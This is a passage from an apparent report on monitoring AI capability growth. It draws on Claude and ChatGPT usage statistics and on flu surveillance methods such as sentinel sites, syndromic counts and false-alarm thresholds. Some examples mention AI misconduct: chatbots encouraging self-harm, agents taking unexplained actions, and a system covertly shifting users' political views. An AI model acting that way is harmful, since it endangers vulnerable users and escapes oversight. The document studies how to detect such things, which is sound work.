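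They then used a language model to turn each skill description and each of 17,951 O*NET task statements into a vector, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They measured the similarity between a skill and a task as the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. A task's score is its average similarity to all the skills, and an occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by task importance. Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, and oral surgeons lowest, at 0.041.

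Across occupations, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.56 with a measure of how well tasks suit reinforcement learning, 0.47 with a measure of what available AI tools can speed up, and 0.26 with actual Claude use. Lee and colleagues conclude that people build agents where the technology can do the work, while chat requires so little investment that it can spread anywhere. The pattern may also arise because the index compares descriptions, and tasks described in terms of data and documents may resemble skill files whether or not anyone has automated them.

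The index is also poor at detecting sudden growth. Suppose a task has an average similarity of 0.1 across 887,568 existing skills, and 1,000 new skills appear, each with a similarity of 0.8. The average rises only to 0.1008. Counting the skills that closely match each task would show the surge much more clearly. The published scores come from a single collection, so they do not include growth rates, although anyone could repeat the method as people publish more skills.

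### Why usage can change when capability does not

Computing and mathematics made up 35% of conversations on Claude's chat site in February 2026, whereas Chatterji and colleagues found that programming was a relatively small share of ChatGPT use. These findings come from different dates, but the two products also attract different people, so someone with only one company's data could badly misjudge how widely people use AI for a given task.

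Product changes can shift usage between platforms. Since August 2025, the share of computing and mathematics tasks has fallen by 18% on Claude's chat site and risen by 14% in the API, partly because Claude Code runs through the API. Someone monitoring only the chat data would think people were using AI less for coding. OpenAI warns that its ChatGPT figures leave out Codex and its business and education products.

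Price and access also affect usage. Johnston and colleagues' growth chart marks the dates when OpenAI opened Codex to free accounts and released Mac and Windows apps. Some of the growth they report therefore reflects easier access.

Employers also decide what their staff may use. In June 2026, almost all OpenAI employees used Codex, compared with 17.3% of users on external business accounts and fewer than 1% of individual users. OpenAI places no limits on its employees' use, while outside companies have their own permissions and security rules. Johnston and colleagues point out that if capability alone determined adoption, use would be similar wherever the same model was available.

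Promoting an AI tool can increase its use in a way that looks like a breakthrough in capability. Codex's share of AI output in the OpenAI departments that adopted it later, such as legal and recruiting, rose from roughly 20% in early April 2026 to 75% within a month. The rise coincided with a company-wide effort to use Codex that included training sessions. The Next Web notes that every statistic in the study comes from OpenAI, which has a financial incentive to promote the product.

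Usage averages can mislead when the mix of users changes. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average hourly wage that Americans earn for the tasks people brought to Claude's chat site fell from $49.3 to $47.9. This happened because new casual users asked about sports results and the weather while coding moved off the site, not because Anthropic's models had become worse.

Suppose half of all users are specialists, and 30% of them delegate long tasks, compared with 2% of casual users. The share of all users who delegate long tasks is then 16%. If specialists fall to a fifth of users but 40% of them now delegate long tasks, the overall share drops to 9.6%, even with casual users still at 2%. Neither group has become less likely to delegate, so monitors need figures for the same group of people over time.

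People may also get better at using the models. On Claude's chat site, users who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, and 3 points more likely when Anthropic compared the two groups on the same tasks. That gap could reflect practice or the kind of people who sign up early.

Some changes in usage are seasonal. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude's chat site between November and February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Comparing the same weeks in different years avoids these seasonal effects, but few products have existed in the same form for long enough to allow it.

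Use may also stop rising because people can't check the results. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. If people respond by delegating less, use will level off while capability continues to improve.

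The amount people use AI for a task is also a poor measure of the task's importance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes 207,049 sessions of research use. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the Claude sessions, though surveyed scientists rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

Dangerous uses are often too rare to appear in usage data. If one conversation in 10 million concerns building a weapon, a sample of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including one. Providers also refuse many such requests, and people who expect a refusal may choose a less restricted model.

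### Does usage give early warning?

Morris and colleagues describe a framework based on economic impact as lagging "by definition". Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users is consistent with a lag. Respondents thought AI could do a larger share of their work than Claude's usage records show it doing, but the survey attracted heavy users, who may rate AI more highly.

A common argument is that some people adopt new abilities much earlier than others, so tracking their use can give early warning of what is coming. Suppose early adopters are 1% of users, and 30% of them start delegating a new kind of task while nobody else does. Use rises by only 0.3 percentage points among all users, which is easy to miss, but by 30 points among early adopters.

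Johnston and colleagues provide some evidence that AI use inside AI companies can be a leading indicator. OpenAI employees used Codex in the second half of 2025 much as outside organisations did in June 2026, so they were roughly six months to a year ahead. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could also be a leading indicator, though of hiring and the organisation of work rather than of AI capability.

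Early adopters are mostly technical people, and they learn about advances in their own work first. At OpenAI, engineers had moved more than half of their AI use to Codex by January 2026, when legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. An early-adopter panel of software engineers would be slow to notice progress in nursing or contract law. A monitor would do better to recruit a few enthusiastic users in each domain and ask them every month which tasks they have started to hand over to AI.

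Whether usage gives early warning also depends on whether the domain has a good benchmark. People can't do useful work with an ability that models lack, so useful work lags capability. If a good benchmark exists, a monitor can run it on the day a model is released, while even early adopters need time to change how they work. In a domain without a benchmark, early adopters may notice an improvement months before anyone writes a test.

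None of these studies tracks use and benchmark scores for the same domain over time, so they can't show which rose first. The clearest sequence is in image generation, where OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and multimedia use has since risen to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages. OpenAI attributes the growth partly to the new release, but also says multimedia use has been rising all year.

Outside researchers could test whether rising use is an early signal of AI progress, since Anthropic now releases monthly usage figures and OpenAI offers its ChatGPT data for download. For each narrow task that has a benchmark, they could compare the month when use began to climb with the month when scores did. If use usually rose first, or only a month or two later, rising use would be a reasonable early signal for similar tasks without a benchmark.

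### Estimating how many kinds of task remain unseen

Usage data can also help with the domains that nobody has listed yet. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed a method for this during their wartime codebreaking. It uses the categories that appear exactly once in a sample:

share of future conversations in unseen categories ≈ categories seen exactly once ÷ conversations sampled

If 180 categories appear exactly once among 10,000 conversations, the estimated chance that the next conversation belongs to a category missing from the sample is 180 ÷ 10,000, or 1.8%. This is because a conversation removed at random from the sample has a 1.8% chance of being the only one in its category, in which case its category doesn't appear among the other 9,999. The next conversation to arrive is in much the same position as the removed one, so its chance of belonging to a missing category is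 about the same.

The unseen 1.8% is probably spread over many rare categories. A category that makes up 3 in 10,000 conversations has only a 5% chance of not appearing in the sample. If the unseen categories are all rarer than that, there are at least 60 of them.

Usage data can reveal new tasks only if the categories can grow. A classifier that has to choose from a fixed list puts a new task into the nearest existing category or under "other", so the task is never counted as new. Anthropic found that almost all the O*NET tasks in its February 2026 sample had appeared in earlier samples. That suggests few tasks on O*NET's list remain unseen, but it doesn't cover tasks missing from the list. A monitor should let software group similar requests without a fixed list. The result then depends on how finely the software divides the requests, so the settings have to stay the same from month to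 month.

The estimate also measures only how often unseen categories occur, not how fast they are growing. An unseen category that makes up one conversation in 100,000 and doubles every month would reach one in 1,000 in less than seven months, but the estimate would be 1.8% whether or not it was growing. To find growth, the monitor can check the 180 categories that appeared only once against the next month's sample. If one of them appears 15 times in the next 10,000 conversations, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the monitor should look at it more closely.

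The estimate also doesn't measure harm, since the 1.8% could be harmless requests, such as poems about pets, or harmful ones, such as attempts to deceive pensioners. Someone has to read short descriptions of the new categories to tell which they are. Privacy rules make that difficult for outsiders, because a category with one conversation falls below any minimum group size. The company would have to review those categories itself, but it could publish the estimate every month without revealing anything about a user.

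## Lessons from disease surveillance

Public-health agencies have long worked on a similar problem, how to notice a disease that nobody is looking for. They can't test everyone for everything, so they combine two methods. In sentinel surveillance, a few chosen sites, such as clinics, report regularly and in detail, and the agency uses their reports to judge what is happening elsewhere. In syndromic surveillance, the agency counts symptoms before anyone has made a diagnosis.

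### How the United States watches for flu

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) combines sentinel surveillance, which relies on a sample of clinics, with syndromic surveillance, which counts symptoms rather than confirmed cases, in ILINet, its network for influenza-like illness. According to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, about 4,000 outpatient providers report each week how many patients they saw and how many of those had a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or sore throat.

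To decide when flu activity is unusual, CDC takes the average share of visits for flu-like illness in weeks with little flu over the last three seasons and adds two standard deviations. For the 2025–26 season, the national threshold is 3.1% of visits. Regional thresholds range from 2.0% around Iowa and Kansas to 4.5% around New York, and CDC advises against applying the national threshold to a region.

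Since the 2021–22 season, ILINet providers have also counted patients whose fever and cough have a known cause other than flu, so the network picks up any infection that produces those symptoms. About 400 laboratories then test samples to find out which viruses are circulating. CDC also collects data from about 83% of US emergency departments, often within 24 hours.

### Where to put the sites

ILINet providers are volunteers, so the network's map partly reflects who agreed to join. Polgreen, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Optimizing Influenza Sentinel Surveillance at the State Level*, looked for better locations in Iowa with a maximal coverage model, which tries to put as many people as possible within a set distance of a site. A quick way to get close to the best answer is to choose sites one at a time:

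1. For each candidate site, count the people who live within the set distance.
2. Choose the site with the highest count.
3. Leave out the people that site covers, count again, and choose the next one.

The 22 sites that Polgreen and colleagues chose with the model covered more than 75% of Iowans. The existing placement covered nearly 600,000 fewer people, a difference of about a fifth of the state's population.

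Scarpino, Dimitrov and Meyers (2012), in *Optimizing Provider Recruitment for Influenza Surveillance Networks*, doubted that coverage was the right goal. They designed a network for Texas by repeatedly adding the provider that most improved predictions of statewide hospital admissions for flu and pneumonia. The choice of goal matters when sites provide the same information. In an invented example, reports from Austin have a correlation of 0.8 with statewide admissions, reports from Dallas 0.78 and reports from a rural county 0.6. Austin alone explains 64% of the variation in admissions. If Austin and Dallas have a correlation of 0.95, adding Dallas raises this only to 64.4%. If Austin and the rural county have a correlation of 0.4, adding the county raises it to 73%, even though the county is the weakest predictor on its own.

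The same thing happened in the Texas simulations. Flu rises and falls almost together in the big cities, probably in part because people travel between them, so only two of the first ten providers chosen were in major population centres. The resulting networks used far fewer providers than the existing one but predicted hospital admissions better. They also predicted admissions better than networks designed for coverage.

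*How many suffice?* (Fairchild, Polgreen and colleagues, 2013) separates a surveillance network's job of measuring how big an outbreak is from its job of tracking when the outbreak starts, peaks and ends. The study simulated Iowa's network using two million billing records from Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes.

| Network of 19 sites in Iowa | Share of cases found | Correlation with the true course of the outbreak |
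|---|---|---|
| Existing volunteer sites | 24.2% | 0.98 |
| Sites chosen for coverage | 28.5% | 0.99 |
| Sites chosen at random | 13.7% | 0.97 |

Seventeen well-placed sites found as many flu cases as the existing 19. Tracking when flu spread took far fewer sites. Two well-placed sites reached a correlation of 0.9, and somewhere between six and eleven matched the existing network (the paper gives inconsistent figures). Even randomly chosen sites tracked timing well, because flu arrives across Iowa at roughly the same time.

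For AI, this means that monitoring a few domains is enough to follow progress that is happening in every domain, but not to catch a surge in just one. Scarpino and colleagues warn that a network tuned to seasonal flu may be poor at detecting a pandemic. They cite a Beijing study in which large hospitals gave the best information on seasonal flu, while smaller provincial hospitals were more useful for H5N1 bird flu.

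The best placement also depends on how the sites are connected. *Efficient sentinel surveillance strategies for preventing epidemics on networks* (2020) simulated outbreaks on many networks of contacts. It was better to spread sentinels across clusters when a network was split into separate ones, and to watch the hubs when a few members had far more contacts than the rest. Herrera, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Disease Surveillance on Complex Social Networks*, suggest a practical way to find well-connected people by recruiting friends of randomly chosen individuals, since someone with many friends is more likely to be named.

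A monitor could try something similar by asking specialists in randomly chosen fields which AI ability would help their work most if it improved. The abilities they named most often would be the likely hubs. Some would probably be abilities used across many fields, such as long-horizon planning.

#### Sites that nobody chooses

Practical constraints also decide which sites an agency uses. When Indonesia applied a 2012 guideline from the World Health Organization (WHO), officials started with 2,165 hospitals. They first narrowed the list to hospitals that had already done respiratory surveillance acceptably (Susilarini, Sitorus and colleagues, 2014, *Application of WHO's guideline for the selection of sentinel sites*). This is a form of streetlight bias, but there is a good reason for it, since even a well-placed site is no use if it doesn't report. In Texas, only about half of the 205 providers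 in the 2009–10 network reported in most weeks.

Combining several data sources can still leave some groups out. *Socioeconomic bias in influenza surveillance* found that ILINet, which tracks outpatient visits for flu-like illness, was critically weak in the poorest US postal areas, and that adding emergency-department records and internet search data didn't fix this. The added sources may have missed many of the same people, such as those who neither see a doctor nor look up their symptoms. Combining AI benchmarks with usage records could leave a similar gap, since both contain a lot of coding and very little nursing.

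Moving surveillance sites can help where adding data does not. *Balancing Human Mobility and Health Care Coverage in Sentinel Surveillance* proposes a new layout for Brazil's network that keeps the number of municipalities at 199 but replaces 108 of them. The new layout covers all 34 of the country's Indigenous health districts.

### How CDC found the 2009 pandemic

Laboratory testing, rather than a rise in symptom counts, revealed the first US cases of the 2009 flu pandemic. In April of that year, CDC identified a new H1N1 virus in two children in southern California with no known connection to each other. One had given a sample for a study of an experimental flu test. The other had visited a clinic that took part in a surveillance project near the Mexican border. Both samples contained influenza A, but standard tests could not match them to any of the usual human types, so they went to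 CDC for further analysis. CDC identified the virus two to three weeks after the children fell ill, when it was already spreading in Mexico.

Luck played a part, since one of the samples came from a study with a different purpose. But a rule also covered samples that fitted no category. Since 2007, any human infection with an unfamiliar influenza A virus has been nationally notifiable, including viruses that standard laboratory methods can't subtype.

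AI monitors could adopt a similar rule with little effort. Testers regularly see behaviour outside the domains they are testing, such as an agent that solves a task in a way nobody knew it could. If they have nowhere to report it, what they saw may never reach the people who need it, as happened with the agents' message board at OpenAI.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated the number of flu patients from Google searches. It looked very good at first. When Scarpino and colleagues treated it as one more provider in Texas, their method selected it before any clinic, and on its own it was about as informative as the state's entire 2008 network. The best networks still combined it with real providers, so the researchers concluded that it could add to traditional surveillance but not replace it.

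In February 2013 *Nature* reported that Google Flu Trends was predicting more than twice the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC was reporting, although Google had built it to predict the CDC's figures. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) gives two main causes. One is "big data hubris", the assumption that a huge dataset can replace careful data collection. The other is "algorithm dynamics", changes in Google's search engine and in how people used it, which altered the link between searches and illness. Google has since deactivated the service, according to ContagionLive's *Improving Influenza Surveillance Systems to Help the Most Vulnerable At-Risk Patients*.

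Lazer and colleagues argue that Google Flu Trends could have largely avoided its errors by regularly correcting its estimates with CDC's figures, which arrived later than Google's but were more reliable.

Cheap AI indicators need the same correction. Suppose an automatic grader passes 60% of a system's legal drafts and lawyers pass 40%. Until the next check by lawyers, the monitor can multiply the automatic score by two-thirds, but this stops working when a new generation of models changes the ratio. Usage records need correction even more, because product changes shift them, just as changes to Google's search engine shifted what people searched for.

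### Surveillance ideas already applied to AI

Several researchers have applied epidemiological methods to AI, mostly to study incidents and outputs. *AI Epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes recording experts' judgements of AI outputs in a standard form and looking for statistical patterns in them, much as epidemiologists could act on evidence about a disease before anyone understood its mechanism.

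In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort each type of AI incident into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated". Before assigning a phase, they correct the counts for reporting delays, media attention and how widely people use the technology. They tested the method on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report collisions and the miles their cars drive, which gives a reliable record for comparison.

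In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, phases inferred from the news-based incident database matched those inferred from California's records little better than chance, with an agreement score of 0.062 (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Experts who read the same data could still pick out the main turning points. The database held 75 incidents over 128 months, or about seven a year, so even a doubling of the rate would take roughly a year to stand out from chance. Incidents were reported after an average of 170 days, in which time a capability that doubles every four months would grow about 2.6-fold.

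*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on separating harm from exposure. If incidents double while use triples, harm per use has fallen by a third, even though a chart of incidents alone would look alarming. The framework calls a harm "escalating" when harm per use rises and exposure does not fall. If the plausible range for either quantity spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst does not classify the harm.

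One example concerns chatbots that encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Matching reports in one database rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025, while the estimated number of cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Counting only reports would have missed almost all of the increase in cases, because some of the later reports described many cases at once.

#### Sentinel domains

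These proposals track harms that have already happened, so they would need to be extended to help choose which capabilities to test. A sentinel domain would be one that tends to improve before others, which a monitor would measure in depth for early warning of jumps elsewhere.

Coding is the obvious candidate for giving early warning of gains in other domains. Anthropic attributes the cyber skill of Claude Mythos Preview partly to training in coding, which suggests that gains in one can carry over to the other. But Anthropic announced both skills at the same time. A clinic in one city can detect flu a week before it reaches the next city, whereas a new model brings all its improvements at once. Coding would give early warning only if it regularly improved one or more releases before other domains. If they improve together, a coding test is still an inexpensive way to decide when to test the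 others, but it gives no advance warning.

Monitors can use past releases to check whether coding moves before cyber. If coding had moved first in four out of five surges, the evidence would be weak, because a result at least that good would occur by chance 19% of the time. Nine out of ten would be convincing, because a result at least that good would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

The Texas method could also help choose sentinels. A monitor could test all twenty domains for a few years, then keep the ones whose gains best predicted the average gain of all twenty. Scarpino and colleagues had 222 weeks of data, and their predictions for a year they had not used to choose providers stopped improving at around 100 providers because the model had begun to fit noise. Three years of quarterly tests would give only 12 gains per domain, which would justify a handful of sentinels at most.

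#### Syndromes

In AI monitoring, a syndrome would be a sign that many capabilities can produce, so a monitor can count it without knowing which capability produced it. The table lists some possible signs.

| Sign | Who could count it | A capability that could cause it | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained actions by AI agents | Developers' security teams | Better planning or cooperation | New logging software that notices old behaviour |
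| Fraud complaints from people who are usually careful | Banks and police | Persuasion or voice imitation | Press coverage that prompts more victims to report |
| Newly discovered software flaws | Software companies | Automated search for flaws | Larger rewards for finding them |
| A sudden fall in the price of one kind of freelance work | Online marketplaces | A skill with no benchmark | Weak demand |

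Counting signs removes the need to list causes, but someone still has to choose the signs. ILINet would miss a disease that causes no fever, and a table like this one would miss an AI system that slowly changed its users' political opinions without anyone complaining. Syndromes also appear only after people have started using a capability, so counting them works best as a backup to direct tests.

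### How many false alarms

Suppose a monitor tests 20 domains every week, and each test has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. Then

false alarms per year = 20 × 52 × 0.01 = 10.4

chance of at least one in a given week = 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

If there are two real surges a year and the monitor catches both, only about 16% of its alarms are real (2 out of 12.4 a year). Staff who find nothing behind five out of six alarms may stop checking them carefully.

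A stricter alarm threshold reduces the problem but delays detection. The figures in the table hold if test noise follows a bell curve and a real surge raises the reading by three standard deviations.

| Alarm line above the normal level | False alarms a year | Chance of one or more in a week | Chance of catching the surge in its first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations (as in ILINet) | 24 | 37% | 84% |
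| 2.33 (a 1% false-alarm rate) | 10 | 18% | 75% |
| 3.1 | 1 | 2% | 46% |

With the strictest threshold, the chance of catching the surge rises to 71% by the second week and 84% by the third. Cutting false alarms from ten a year to one seems well worth a two-week delay.

Retesting also reduces false alarms. If the monitor repeats each alarming test with new questions, and the retest also has a 1% false-alarm rate, only about one false alarm in ten years would pass both tests. The questions must be new because a leaked question set would produce the same error twice. A single retest would also reject a quarter of the real surges in this example, so the monitor should test any domain whose alarm was not confirmed again the following week.

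These figures require an estimate of the noise, which CDC gets from periods with little flu. In those periods, the share of laboratory samples that test positive changes by an average of 0.16 percentage points a week, and two standard deviations come to 0.37 points, so CDC counts only changes of about 0.5 points or more as real. Someone monitoring AI capabilities can estimate the noise by running an unchanged model on the same kind of test many times.

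Most domains also don't need weekly testing, because a model's abilities mostly stay the same until its developer updates it. If a monitor tested 20 domains on each of 15 important releases a year, a 1% error rate would give three false alarms a year, compared with about ten from weekly testing. Weekly counts make more sense for syndromes, since people find new ways to use the same model.

### Where the analogy fails

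A clinic joining ILINet does not make flu spread faster in its town, but a public AI test gives developers something to aim at and sometimes to train on. A sentinel domain might therefore improve early because it was chosen as a sentinel, and its gains would no longer be good evidence of progress in other domains. Keeping the questions private helps, although developers will still know which subject is being monitored.

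Flu also returns every winter. Iowa's researchers had eight complete seasons of records to learn from, and the quiet months give CDC a normal level to compare with. AI capabilities have no quiet season, and a domain may surge only once, so an alarm line for AI has to apply to the rate of improvement. If a domain gained 3, 4, 2 and 3 points in the last four quarters, CDC's rule of the average plus two standard deviations would put the line at a gain of 4.6 points. Four readings are far too few to set that line precisely, so a monitor should treat a gain above it as a reason to look closer.

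Infections spread along routes that researchers can map, such as roads and flights, and Brazil's redesign used these routes to decide where to put surveillance sites. Nobody has a comparable map of how gains spread between AI domains, and a new training method could change the pattern within months. This is the main weakness of using sentinel domains to monitor AI, so a few sentinels should not replace a rotating sample of other domains.

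Alarms are also harder to confirm for AI than for disease. When visits for fever and cough rise, a laboratory can usually identify the virus responsible. Investigators may disagree about whether a rise in AI incidents comes from a new ability, weaker safeguards or more users. The closest equivalent to a laboratory test is a controlled evaluation of the model involved. Outsiders can run one only if they know which model it was and can still access it.

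Where AI monitors do have access, they can rerun last year's model alongside this year's on identical tasks, whereas epidemiologists can't repeat last winter's epidemic. Developers can also test a model before anyone outside the company has used it, while epidemiologists tracking flu have to wait for people to fall ill.
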